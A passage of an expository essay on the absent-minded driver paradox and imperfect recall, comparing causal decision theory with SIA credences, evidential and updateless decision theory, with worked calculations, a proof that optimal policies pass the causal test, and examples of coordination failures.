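Since q stays fixed while he chooses p, this is a straight line in p. It slopes upward if q is below 2/3, so he should continue with certainty, and downward if q is above 2/3, so he should exit with certainty. In both cases his choice of p at this intersection differs from the q he expects to use at the other, although the two intersections look the same to him. Only q = 2/3 avoids this mismatch. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from p = 2/3. The factor 4 − 6q is also the slope of U at q, which is an instance of a general theorem about updateless policies.

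The only change from the earlier calculation is the value of the first intersection, which was p(4 − 3p) and is now p(4 − 3q). When the driver considered lowering p to 1/3, he counted the benefit of exiting more often at the second intersection as well. If he can change only the present choice, he can't count that benefit, and the gain of 0.2 disappears.

Aumann, Hart and Perry call a policy that passes this test "action-optimal", and one that is best at the start "planning-optimal". Action-optimality is the causal test with SIA credences. Piccione and Rubinstein had included it in their original paper as the "modified multiselves approach", after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and had shown that it restores 2/3. So the two sides agreed on the calculation but disagreed about whether this was the only correct way for the driver to think.

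The plan p = 2/3 passes the test, but the test gives the driver no positive reason to follow it. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting for certain looks just as good to him as randomising. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asks why the driver should not simply remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. One of Dai's guesses is that this seems to ignore the probability of being at the first intersection, which intuitively ought to matter.

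Dai also points out that no plan passes the test if the driver cannot randomise. If he always continues, exiting is better here, and if he always exits, continuing is better. Aumann, Hart and Perry had speculated that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that this version was not particularly interesting, but the two replied that it shows the paradox at full strength. They argued that rationality concerns choice from whatever alternatives an agent has, and those may not include a randomising device. This seems right, so the reply by Aumann, Hart and Perry covers only drivers who can randomise.

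Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found another limit. The argument assumes that the agent's decision points fall into separate groups, and that the agent cannot tell apart the points within a group. But a driver might recognise the first intersection when he is there, and still be unable to rule it out when he is at the second. Board constructs a case with this kind of information in which a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal.

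### Why the trip looks better from the road

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern examined how the trip's value to the driver changes even if he keeps his plan. In the bar, the trip is worth 4/3 to him. At an intersection, where his credence in being at the first is 3/5, it is worth 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5. So in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse that price at the first intersection, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach it.

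As Piccione and Rubinstein explain, Grove and Halpern assigned probabilities to pairs of a complete trip and an intersection on it. If each trip's probability is split equally among its intersections, as under SSA, the average payoff over the pairs is still 4/3. If each intersection gets the trip's full probability, as under SIA, the average rises to 8/5, because trips through both intersections count twice and only those trips pay anything.

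Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, removed the choice of route. A passenger who forgets the intersections he has passed sits in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each one. At the start, his probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an intersection, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is the first, so the probability becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Suppose he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. He would expect to lose $5 by buying it at the start and to gain $3.33 by buying it at an intersection.

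Both answers are correct. If he buys at every intersection, he holds one losing ticket with probability 1/2, two losing tickets with probability 1/4 and two winning tickets with probability 1/4. On average he makes

½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × $140 = $5

A ticket is a bad buy for the passenger at the first intersection and a good buy at the second. He cannot tell the two apart, so he does best to buy at both. At the start he knows that he has not reached the second intersection, so he should refuse a ticket then. He plans to buy at the intersections and has no reason to regret that plan when he reaches them. Aumann and his co-authors conclude that a probability can change without new information and without inconsistency. They give a second example, with ordinary forgetting, in which a probability of 1/3 is certain to become 1/2.

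The driver's credence of 3/5 and his higher valuation of the trip lead him to depart from his plan only when he combines them with the assumption that he is also choosing for a later intersection.

Itzhak Gilboa proposed a way to describe the problem without any absent-mindedness. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), he argued that one should never model a problem so that the same indistinguishable situation can occur twice in one history. He replaced the driver with two agents who want the same thing. Chance decides which of them handles the first intersection, with equal probability, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If one continues with probability p and the other with probability q, their expected payoff is

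½ p(4 − 3q) + ½ q(4 − 3p) = 2p + 2q − 3pq

Neither can gain by changing if both continue with probability 2/3, and no other plan that the two share has this property.

In this model, the value changes through ordinary learning. An agent is certain to get a turn if chance puts it first, and gets one with probability 2/3 if chance puts it second. The overall probability is 5/6, so an agent learns something when it gets a turn. The trip is then worth 8/5 to it. If an agent never gets a turn, the other agent must have exited at the first intersection, so the trip is worth 0. The average is 5/6 × 8/5 = 4/3, which is the value in the bar.

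Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the driver does not see himself as two agents who might go in either order, and that describing him this way rules out by definition the possibility that he controls his later choice. The two-agent game also has a solution that the original problem lacks. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, neither can do better by changing alone, and their average payoff is 2, which no forgetful driver can achieve. Lipman (1997) compared the contributions in *More Absentmindedness*. Lambert and colleagues report his view that Gilboa and Aumann's group made the same argument in different forms.

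### What a later self can find out

Battigalli asked how a later self could act on a change of plan that it has no way of noticing. His *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives an example in which nobody faces the same situation twice. A player can take 3 for certain or enter a gamble. In the gamble she holds 2 and sees a random move, which is equally likely to go left or right. She can then keep the 2 or stake it. If she stakes it, she forgets the random move and has to guess which way it went. A correct guess gives her 5 if the move was left and 6 if it was right, and a wrong guess gives her nothing. Her best plan is to enter the gamble, keep the 2 after left, stake it after right, and guess "right" whenever she has staked it. This plan gives her an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

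Suppose she sees the random move go left. On Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of time consistency, she now has reason to change her plan, because staking the 2 and guessing "left" would give her 5. Battigalli replies that she cannot carry out the new plan. By the time she guesses, she will have forgotten the random move and will assume that she followed her original plan. She will infer that the move went right, guess "right" and lose everything.

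He therefore proposes a weaker requirement, *constrained time consistency*. A player who reconsiders may change her present act. She may also change what she would do in situations her original plan could never have led to, since reaching one would show her that she had departed from the plan. Everywhere else, she must expect to follow the plan. Every best plan meets this requirement, but so do some inferior ones. The driver's plan of 2/3 can take him to the second intersection, so he must treat his choice there as settled.

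Piccione and Rubinstein thought this suitable for a team whose members cannot share all their information, but doubted that it applied everywhere. In their example, an officer on a battlefield can see the enemy and an artillery officer cannot. The first officer may be able to send an order to fire even without being able to describe the enemy's position. Likewise, someone might forget a long report but remember what she decided after reading it. This is a fair point about some kinds of forgetting, but if the player in the gamble could remember the order "guess left", that memory would be part of her later observation, and she would face a different decision problem.

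In a separate paper, Halpern assumed that the driver reviews his plan only at the first intersection, which sets α = 1 and restores 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein saw one possible reason for this assumption. A driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first intersection. But they asked why a driver who is content with his plan should conclude the same.

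### How far a choice reaches

Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that any of these replies settled the matter. They found it "possible and even plausible" that the driver controls only the present intersection, but saw no compelling reason to make this the only reading. Lipman also denied that there is one true way to model an agent with imperfect recall. He described an approach in which the driver assumes that whatever strategy he picks will apply now and at any later intersection, which again leads him to exit with probability 5/9.

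Piccione and Rubinstein imagined that the driver consults a program that computes the rational strategy from the payoffs. After seeing the answer, he can type Y to carry it out, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability p* at this intersection and any later one. A rational driver, they suggest, should type Y whatever p* is. But if the program's answer is 2/3 and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, N has the higher expected payoff for every p* between 0 and 2/3. The only answer that never gives him a reason to type N is 4/9. They add that one could easily devise another test that a program answering 4/9 would fail.

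However, the keyboard gives the driver a power that he lacked before, since one keystroke at the first intersection also settles what he does at the second. A planner in the bar who knew about the keyboard would want to use this power. Suppose p* = 1/3 and the driver types N with probability n whenever he has the choice. The trip is then worth

4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3

which is highest at n = 1/4, where it equals 1.375. Typing N some of the time is therefore part of the best plan for the new problem, and his wish to do so on the road does not conflict with it. Typing N every time would bring the value down to 1.

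Without a keyboard, the driver who revises his plan to 1/3 has to assume that the new p will somehow apply at a later intersection. He does not assume that it applied at an earlier one, because he keeps the credence of 3/5 that follows from the old plan. A causal agent can reasonably think that a decision affects the future and not the past, but this decision has to affect a driver who will have forgotten it. If he could pass a decision on to his later self, a much better one would be to continue here and exit at the next intersection, which is worth 3/5 × 4 + 2/5 × 1 = 2.8 at his present credences. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude this instruction by requiring the same probabilities at both intersections, but it is hard to see how forgetting could erase it and not a new value of p.

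They also give a different reason for expecting a choice to carry over. The driver will face identical circumstances later, so what he does now is evidence of what he will do then. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make a rational driver treat a change in his action as a one-off. This is an evidential argument, and it applies to the past as much as to the future. If the driver does now what he does at every intersection, he also did it at any earlier one, so his credence about where he is should change with his choice. If he then judges each p by the whole trip, he is back to the planning problem and its answer of 2/3. If he instead averages over the two intersections, with a credence that changes with p, he gets about 0.53, as a commenter on Dai's post worked out.

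In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein suggested that this dependence might be the source of the trouble. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he does at intersections. They mentioned giving up the maximisation of expected utility in such cases as a possible response, but did not endorse this or any other resolution. They did think it obvious that, if the driver can commit himself in the bar to continuing with probability 2/3, he should.

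## Why every updateless policy passes the causal test

For the driver, 4 − 6p is both the slope of his expected utility and the quantity that determines whether continuing is causally better than exiting. The same agreement holds in every memoryless Cartesian environment, whatever the payoffs and however many observations, actions and instances there are.

### The theorem

A causal agent that follows policy π and makes observation o values an action a by weighting each Q_π(s, a) by its credence in s. We can write the result as

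C_π(o, a) = Σ_s SIA_π(s | o) · Q_π(s, a)

where s ranges over the states that produce o. Call this the *causal value* of a on o. When the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing both have a causal value of 8/5.

The theorem concerns any policy π that maximises U(π), the expected utility before the run begins. If the agent has some chance of observing o under π, and π assigns positive probability to action a on o, then no other action has a higher causal value on o than a.

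Therefore, if an updateless policy randomises between several actions on the same observation, those actions all have the same causal value. This is why the driver is indifferent at p = 2/3.

The theorem does not apply to observations that the policy never leads to. Suppose an agent can take $3 or go through a door, behind which it must choose between $2 and nothing. The best policies take the $3, and their expected utility is the same whatever they prescribe behind the door. One of them prescribes taking nothing there, although an agent behind the door would have good causal reason to take the $2. Piccione and Rubinstein state their version of the test only for situations that the policy reaches with positive probability. Taylor's version omits the denominator F_π(o), so every action behind the door gets a value of 0 and the policy passes.

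For agents with perfect recall, game theorists already had a stronger result, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the "no single improvement" property. Under this property, a plan is optimal if the agent can never gain by changing a single decision and leaving the rest of the plan alone. With imperfect recall, a best policy still passes this kind of check, but some inferior policies pass it too.

### The proof

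To prove the theorem, we show that any policy that fails the causal test is worse than some other policy. Suppose π takes action a with positive probability on observation o, but action b has a higher causal value there. Let π_ε be the policy that moves a small probability ε from a to b on o and otherwise agrees with π. The agent uses the same policy throughout, so the change affects every instance at which it observes o.

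To add up the effects, we can introduce the change one step at a time. Imagine an agent that follows π_ε for the first n steps of a run and π afterwards. (An agent in the model could not do this, because it cannot count steps, but we only need it for the calculation.) Increasing n by one changes what this agent does at a single step. If the run is in some state s with observation o at that step, the agent now takes b instead of a with an extra probability of ε, and then follows π. Its expected utility changes by

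ε · [Q_π(s, b) − Q_π(s, a)]

If the run is anywhere else at that step, or has already ended, nothing changes.

We now weight this amount by the probability that the run is in s at that step, and add up the results for all states and steps. When n = 0, the imaginary agent follows π throughout, so its expected utility is U(π). As n grows, its expected utility approaches U(π_ε), because the run becomes less and less likely to last more than n steps. For each state, the probabilities add up to its visit frequency under the new policy, which we can write as F_ε(s). The total change is therefore

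U(π_ε) − U(π) = ε · Σ_s F_ε(s) · [Q_π(s, b) − Q_π(s, a)]

This equation is exact for every possible ε. For a small ε, the frequencies F_ε(s) are close to the old frequencies F_π(s), with differences roughly proportional to ε. Using the old frequencies instead introduces an error roughly proportional to ε². By the definition of SIA, F_π(s) equals F_π(o) · SIA_π(s | o), so we get

U(π_ε) − U(π) = ε · F_π(o) · [C_π(o, b) − C_π(o, a)] + terms of order ε²

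We assumed that the agent sometimes observes o and that b has the higher causal value, so the first term on the right is positive. Halving ε halves this term but reduces the rest to about a quarter of its size. For a small enough ε, the first term is therefore larger than the rest, and π_ε has a higher expected utility than π, so π was not a best policy.

The terms of order ε² come from interactions between instances. What the agent does at one instance can greatly affect the value of what it does at another, but a small change in the policy seldom alters both acts. If the change alters one act in a hundred, it alters both of two acts only about once in ten thousand runs.

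In the driver's case we can write the interaction out. Suppose he raises his probability of continuing from p to p + ε. Continuing instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses him 3 at the second. Under the new policy, he reaches the first with frequency 1 and the second with frequency p + ε. The exact equation gives

ε · [(4 − 3p) − 3(p + ε)] = ε(4 − 6p) − 3ε²

which is also what we get by subtracting U(p) from U(p + ε). The last term is due to trips on which the change makes him continue at both intersections. If p = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the main term is a gain of 0.1 and the interaction takes away 0.03. If ε = 0.01, the gain is 0.01 and the interaction takes away only 0.0003.

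If he instead makes the largest possible change, ε = 1/2, he always continues. The main term of 0.5 is then smaller than the interaction of 0.75, so he ends up 0.25 worse off. So when he plans to continue with probability 1/2, the causal test gives him a reason to continue somewhat more often, but always continuing would be a mistake.

### Causal value as a slope

The same result has a compact form. Treat each action probability as a separate variable, ignoring for the moment that the probabilities for one observation must add up to 1. The partial derivative of U with respect to π(a | o) is the rate at which U rises as we increase that probability and leave the others alone. It is equal to the visit frequency of the observation times the causal value of the action:

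∂U/∂π(a | o) = F_π(o) · C_π(o, a)

For the driver, let c be his probability of continuing and e his probability of exiting, so U = 4ce + c². The derivative of U is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = p and e = 1 − p, these equal 4 − 2p and 4p. He reaches 1 + p intersections on average, so the causal values are (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing and 4p/(1 + p) for exiting. The value of continuing exceeds the value of exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of U with respect to p, 4 − 6p, divided by 1 + p.

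Piccione and Rubinstein proved their version of the theorem by comparing two of these derivatives. If the agent takes action a on observation o three times in some history, that history's term in the polynomial for U contains π(a | o) three times as a factor. By the product rule, the term's derivative is a sum of three parts. In each part, one of the three factors becomes 1 and the other two stay the same.

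Changing one factor to 1 and leaving the others alone amounts to supposing that the agent is certain to take action a at the corresponding instance and follows its policy everywhere else. A causal agent supposes exactly this when it considers one act and holds its other instances fixed.

We can see this in the longer road with three intersections, where U = c³ + 10c²e.

| Intersection | Visit frequency | Value of continuing | Value of exiting |
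|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | c² + 10ce | 0 |
| Second | c | c + 10e | 0 |
| Third | c² | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying each value by its frequency and adding the results gives 3c² + 20ce for continuing and 10c² for exiting. These are the two partial derivatives of U. They are equal when c = 20/27 (about 0.74), which is the driver's best plan. He then reaches an average of about 2.29 intersections per trip, and both actions have a causal value of about 2.40.

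### Why a causal agent can ignore its copies

An updateless agent takes into account that all its instances act alike. A causal agent ignores this when it chooses an act, but by the theorem it still has no reason to depart from the updateless agent's policy, because the SIA credences already account for the number of instances.

If Beauty buys the 60-cent ticket at every waking, her average gain of 10 cents per experiment comes to about $100 over 1,000 experiments. An updateless Beauty divides this total by the 1,000 experiments. A causal Beauty with SIA credences divides it by the 1,500 wakings and finds that each ticket gains her 6⅔ cents. Both divide the same total by a positive number, so they must agree about whether buying is worthwhile.

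In general, changing the policy changes the act at every instance in a run. An updateless agent adds up the effects within each run, then averages these totals over runs. A causal agent considers the effect at a single instance, but with SIA it gives a run with twice as many matching instances twice the weight. Multiplying the causal agent's average effect per instance by the expected number of instances gives the updateless agent's average total per run.

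Beauty's tickets pay off separately, so the two calculations agree for a change of any size. When acts interact, as they do on the driver's road, the calculations agree only for small changes. This is enough to prove the theorem, because no small change can improve a best policy. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) explain the link in terms of evidential decision theory. An evidential agent considers making an action more probable at every instance, and here the increase must be small. The main effect of such a change is the causal value multiplied by the visit frequency.

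The effect at each instance has to count exactly once. The driver who revised his whole plan at an intersection arrived at 4/9 because he counted one effect twice. Suppose that he plans to continue with probability q and considers raising it slightly. Weighted by how often he reaches each intersection, the change is worth 4 − 3q per unit of increase at the first and −3q at the second. These add up to 4 − 6q, which is zero at q = 2/3. But the driver counted the effect at the second intersection once because a change made at the first would also apply there, and again because he might already be there. His total was therefore 4 − 9q, which is zero at q = 4/9.

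Conitzer gives another example of double counting, with a Beauty who has thirder credences but follows evidential decision theory. At each waking she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed tails. In advance, the expected payoff is ½ × 5 = 2.5 for always choosing Left and ½ × 2 × 2 = 2 for always choosing Right. On waking, the evidential thirder values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3. She values Right at ⅔ × 2 × 2 = 8/3, because she takes her choice as a sign that she chooses Right at both tails wakings. So she chooses Right, the worse policy. She counts the second tails waking twice, once in raising her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and again in adding up the payoffs. A causal thirder counts only the payoff from her current choice, so she values Right at ⅔ × 2 = 4/3 and chooses Left.

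Under SIA, multiplying a causal agent's expected value by his visit frequency also counts payoffs twice, but this does not affect his choice. When the driver follows his best plan, his causal value of 8/5 times his visit frequency of 5/3 is 8/3, which is twice the trip's expected payoff of 4/3. The payoff is counted twice because every trip with a nonzero payoff goes through both intersections. The driver chooses by the difference in value between continuing and exiting, and each part of that difference is the effect of one act at one intersection.

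### Where the result came from

The theorem is Proposition 3 of Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper. They did not describe it in terms of causal decision theory, but proved that every optimal strategy is "modified multiself consistent". Their proof covers finite decision trees, in which the length of a run is limited.

Taylor found the result independently in 2016, while looking for a more direct description of how an updateless agent behaves. Her proof, much like the one above, adds up the effects of a small change over every visit to an observation. It requires only that the expected number of steps in a run be finite, so it also covers environments where a run can return to the same state and has no maximum length. She concluded that within this class of problems, an updateless agent acts like a causal agent with SIA credences that also has some way of choosing the best policy that passes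 the causal test.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer returned to the subject in a 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* Tewolde and colleagues credit them, along with Piccione and Rubinstein, with describing, in terms of expected utility at the start, exactly which policies pass the causal test.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also trace the theorem to Piccione and Rubinstein. They describe it as a result about problems in which anything that depends on the agent's policy does so through exact copies of the agent. They say that the best policy is "compatible" with CDT and thirding. The word is suitably modest, because the theorem guarantees only that a causal agent who already expects to follow a best policy has no reason to depart from it. It does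 not show how a causal agent would come to expect this.

### The causal test as a condition from optimisation

Mathematicians have a standard test for whether a point could be the maximum of a function when its variables must satisfy certain constraints. They call points that pass it *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points*, or KKT points. In our case the function is U, and the constraints are that no action probability is negative and that the probabilities for each observation add up to 1. A policy π is a KKT point if there is a number κ(o) for each observation such that

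- ∂U/∂π(a | o) = κ(o) for every action a that π uses on o;
- ∂U/∂π(a | o) ≤ κ(o) for every action a that π does not use on o.

If two actions that the policy uses had different derivatives, we could raise U by moving some probability from the action with the lower derivative to the other. An unused action may have a lower derivative, because we cannot reduce its probability below zero. For example, when Beauty always buys the ticket, the derivative for refusing is 10 cents lower than the derivative for buying.

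By the identity above, each derivative equals F_π(o) · C_π(o, a). If the agent sometimes observes o, we can divide both conditions by F_π(o). Every action in use then has the same causal value, and no unused action has a higher one, which is the causal test. If the agent never observes o, every derivative is 0 and the conditions hold with κ(o) = 0. A policy therefore passes the causal test exactly when it is a KKT point, as Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023. For the driver's best plan, κ is 8/3, and dividing by his visit frequency of 5/3 gives a causal value of 8/5, as before.

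The theorem is an instance of a general fact, since the maximum of any smooth function under constraints of this kind is a KKT point. It also implies that every finite decision tree has at least one policy that passes the causal test, because expected utility there is a polynomial and reaches a maximum somewhere in the range of possible policies. Games with several players have no single function for everyone to maximise, and with imperfect recall they may have no equilibrium of the usual kind. But Lambert and colleagues showed that every finite game has at least one modified multiselves equilibrium.

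A nearly optimal policy can still clearly fail the causal test. If the driver continues with probability 0.6, his trip is worth 1.32, only 1% less than the maximum. Yet at an intersection, continuing has a causal advantage of 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 over exiting. For rare observations, the loss in policy value can be much smaller relative to the causal advantage. If an agent makes some observation once in 1,000 runs, a choice that reduces its payoff by 1 each time lowers the value of its policy by only 0.001.

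Tewolde and colleagues warn that when a computer finds a policy approximately, a small error in the derivative can become a very large error in the causal value if the visit frequency is tiny. They show that finding a policy that approximately passes the causal test is complete for the class CLS ("continuous local search") when a lower limit on the positive visit frequencies is easy to compute. No fast general method is known for the hardest problems in this class. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but problems in CLS cannot be NP-hard unless a widely held assumption about NP is false.

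The identity also suggests a way to search for policies. At each step, one computes how much the agent would gain by changing its act at a single instance, then shifts some probability towards the better acts. Suppose the driver starts with p = 1/2 and repeatedly raises p by a tenth of the slope 4 − 6p. He gets 0.6, then 0.64, then 0.656, and approaches 2/3. If he instead switched completely to the act with the higher causal value at each step, he would alternate forever between always continuing and always exiting.

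Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of this kind on 61 decision problems. The standard method, projected gradient descent (used here for ascent), moves the policy in the direction given by the derivatives and then adjusts the probabilities to make them valid. It could handle much larger problems than the commercial solver that looks for the best policy.

A family of methods called *regret matching* usually converged many times faster than gradient descent, often by several orders of magnitude, and found policies that were at least as good and often better. For each action, a regret-matching program keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then gives each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total. By the identity, the amount it adds at each step is the visit frequency times the action's causal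 advantage over the current policy. These methods still search for a policy that passes the causal test, which may not be the best policy.

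## Policies that pass the causal test without being best

The theorem does not hold in reverse, because some policies pass the causal test without being best. Wei Dai showed this by changing the driver's payoffs. In his variant, turning off at the first intersection is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

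U(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

He should continue every time, which is worth 2. But suppose he expects to exit every time. When he comes to an intersection, he concludes that it is the first, since he never gets any further. Exiting there is worth 1, while continuing is worth 0 because he expects to exit at the second intersection. He has no causal reason to change, so always exiting passes the test even though it is worth only 1. Dai thought this made CDT with SIA look implausible as an account of how to choose.

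At the first intersection, exiting is worth 1 and continuing is worth 2p. At the second, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2. The driver reaches them with frequencies 1 and p, so exiting has a causal value of 1/(1 + p) and continuing has a causal value of (2p + 2p)/(1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p). Three policies therefore pass the causal test: always exiting (p = 0), continuing with probability 1/4, and always continuing (p = 1).

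| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff | Causal value of exiting | Causal value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/8 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

At p = 1/4 the driver is indifferent between his two acts, yet this is his worst policy, since U(p) = 7/8 + 2(p − 1/4)² is smallest there. He is indifferent because the slope of U is zero, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

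A driver who expects to continue with probability slightly above 1/4 has a reason to continue, and one slightly below has a reason to exit, so a small disturbance would move him away from p = 1/4. Always exiting is more stable, because exiting has the higher causal value for every p below 1/4. The loss from always exiting can also be as large as we like, since the policy would still pass the causal test if driving past both intersections were worth a million.

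### A gain that takes two changes

The driver who always exits would have to continue twice to gain anything. If he raises his probability of continuing from 0 to ε, his expected payoff changes by

U(ε) − U(0) = −ε + 2ε²

The term −ε is the loss from giving up the first exit when he will still take the second. The term 2ε² is the gain from trips on which he continues at both intersections. The change improves his expected payoff only if ε is more than 1/2. A causal agent considers one instance at a time and holds the others fixed, so its calculation includes the loss and leaves out the gain.

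Game theorists call this a coordination failure. Two people who want exactly the same thing can both end up with a bad result if each expects the other to choose badly. Suppose Gilboa's two agents, who share the driving and do not know who goes first, took this road. If each expected the other to exit, each would do best to exit too.

Each copy's knowledge that the other reasons as it does is consistent with every policy in the table, so it does not ensure that the copies follow the best one. If the driver's reasoning leads him to exit, he is right to expect it to lead him to exit at the other intersection too, and given that expectation he is right to exit. Something other than the causal test has to determine which policy he expects to follow.

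### Observations that the policy never leads to

The driver can end up with a bad policy even if he can tell the intersections apart. Suppose he plans to exit at both. At the first, he expects to exit at the second if he gets there, so exiting now is better, since it pays 1 instead of 0. His plan for the second intersection is a mistake, because continuing there would pay 2. The policy still passes the causal test, because exiting at the first intersection means he never reaches the second, and the test puts no constraint on an observation with a visit frequency of zero.

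Game theorists have a stricter standard called *sequential equilibrium*, which requires a player to act well even in situations that the player's plan would never lead to. One way to apply it is to suppose that the player sometimes makes mistakes, so that every act has some small probability. The driver with a good memory would then occasionally reach the second intersection. He ought to continue there, and once he plans to, he ought to continue at the first as well.

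Slips do not help the forgetful driver. If he continues by mistake one time in 100, exiting has a causal value of about 0.99 and continuing about 0.04, so under causal decision theory he should still exit whenever he does not slip.

Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, argue that the usual definition of sequential equilibrium gives poor results when players forget, and that some simple games then have no sequential equilibrium. In their replacement, a player chooses a whole strategy before the game and sticks to it. The strategy must be optimal even in situations it does not lead to, but the player compares it only with strategies that treat indistinguishable situations alike. This rules out always exiting, because the player compares whole strategies rather than single acts.

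### An evidential test between the two

An agent following EDT with SSA considers a larger change than a causal agent does. It supposes that the action probabilities it adopts on its present observation will apply at every instance of that observation, while its behaviour on other observations stays the same. It then prefers the probabilities that give the highest expected utility at the start. We say a policy passes the *evidential test* if no change of this kind would improve it.

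Every best policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal test. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer. This is because if no change can improve a policy, then no change confined to one observation can. If no change confined to one observation can improve it, then no small change of that kind can, which is all the causal test requires.

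Always exiting on Dai's road passes the causal test but fails the evidential test. Because the road has only one observation, the evidential agent can consider continuing at both intersections, and it chooses the best policy. It may not choose the best policy when there are more observations.

A game that Tewolde and colleagues use as their running example separates all three standards. On one observation, the agent chooses left, centre or right. If it goes left, it makes the same observation again and chooses again. On another observation, it chooses up or down. Going left, then right, then up pays 5. Going right at once and then down pays 1. Every other route pays nothing. With l and r for the probabilities of left and right, and u for the probability of up, the expected utility is

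U = 5lru + r(1 − u)

| Policy | Expected utility | Causal test | Evidential test | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then up | 0 | passes | fails | no |
| Right, then down | 1 | passes | passes | no |
| Left or right with probability 1/2 each, then up | 5/4 | passes | passes | yes |

An agent that always goes to the centre gains nothing by departing from this policy once, because it needs one left and one right to get the 5. If it goes left once, it will go to the centre next time. If it goes right once, it will then go up, which yields nothing without an earlier left. The evidential agent can consider tossing a coin between left and right at every instance, which would raise its expected utility to 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4. It has to consider randomised choices to find this improvement, because always going left and always going right are both worth 0 while it plans to go up.

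Even a tiny change of this sort would help. If the agent moves a probability ε away from the centre and splits it equally between left and right, it gains 5ε²/4. The causal test misses this gain because the gain has no term proportional to ε. So a policy can pass the causal test without being the best even among policies very close to it.

An agent that always goes right and then down cannot do better by changing its behaviour on only one of the two observations. To reach 5/4, it has to change its behaviour on both together, and neither test covers that.

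The causal and evidential tests can disagree only when the agent is absent-minded, meaning that the same observation can occur twice in one run. Otherwise, changing the policy on one observation changes at most one act, so the tests agree. Even then, a policy can pass both tests without being best.

### Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the updateless theory

In 2010, Dai found a coordination failure in his own theory. Suppose someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

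In the original theory, now called version 1.0, the agent takes its input and looks for the best output on that input, allowing for what that output implies about its other instances. Copy 1 therefore has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 1 gets nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, so both options look worth $10 and copy 1 may as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

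Dai's repair, version 1.1, uses policy selection. The agent compares four rules: both choose A, both choose B, 1 chooses A and 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two earn $10 for each copy. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so both might settle on "1 chooses A and 2 chooses B". Each copy looks at its number only after settling on a rule. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers the winning rule never has to calculate expected utilities again.

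Both copies choosing A fails even the causal test, since a copy that expects the other to choose A should choose B. Besides the two good rules, the only policy that passes is for both copies to toss a fair coin, which earns each $5 on average. It passes because, if one copy tosses a coin, the other averages $5 whatever it does. The coin-tossing policy also passes the evidential test, because the copies make different observations.

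The theorem about best policies is sometimes summarized as "UDT = CDT + SIA", but the two sides are not equivalent, since CDT with SIA accepts policies that UDT rejects. A more careful formulation equated CDT + SIA with UDT 1.0 and credited the extra coordination to UDT 1.1. Dai rejected this too, because both intersections in his road example give the agent's program the same input. UDT 1.0 evaluates what happens if the program returns "continue" on that input. Since that output determines the agent's action at both intersections, UDT 1.0 finds the best policy without the changes made in UDT 1.1.

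Dai ranked the theories by how much coordination they achieve. CDT with SIA cannot coordinate even the instances that make the same observation. EDT with SSA can coordinate those, but not instances that make different observations. UDT 1.0 can probably coordinate some instances that make different observations, though at least some cases require UDT 1.1.

Version 1.0's place in this ranking depends on how the agent works out what its output implies about its other instances, a problem Dai had left unsolved. A version 1.0 agent could solve the A-or-B problem if it had suitable beliefs about how the copies' outputs are related.

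On a stricter reading, in which the agent acts only on what it can prove about its payoff, version 1.0 fails at easier tasks. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press. Each gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. A causal agent obeys regardless of what it expects the other copy to do, because obeying gains it $400 if the other obeys and $100 if the other does not. A strict version 1.0 agent may not find a proof of how much it would get by obeying, because the payoff also depends on how its program responds to the other copy's instructions. We can therefore rely on Dai's ranking only if we give version 1.0 reasonable beliefs as well as proofs.

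### When another policy looks better from inside

If several policies pass the causal test, an agent could choose among them after making an observation instead of at the start, and it might then prefer one that is not best ex ante.

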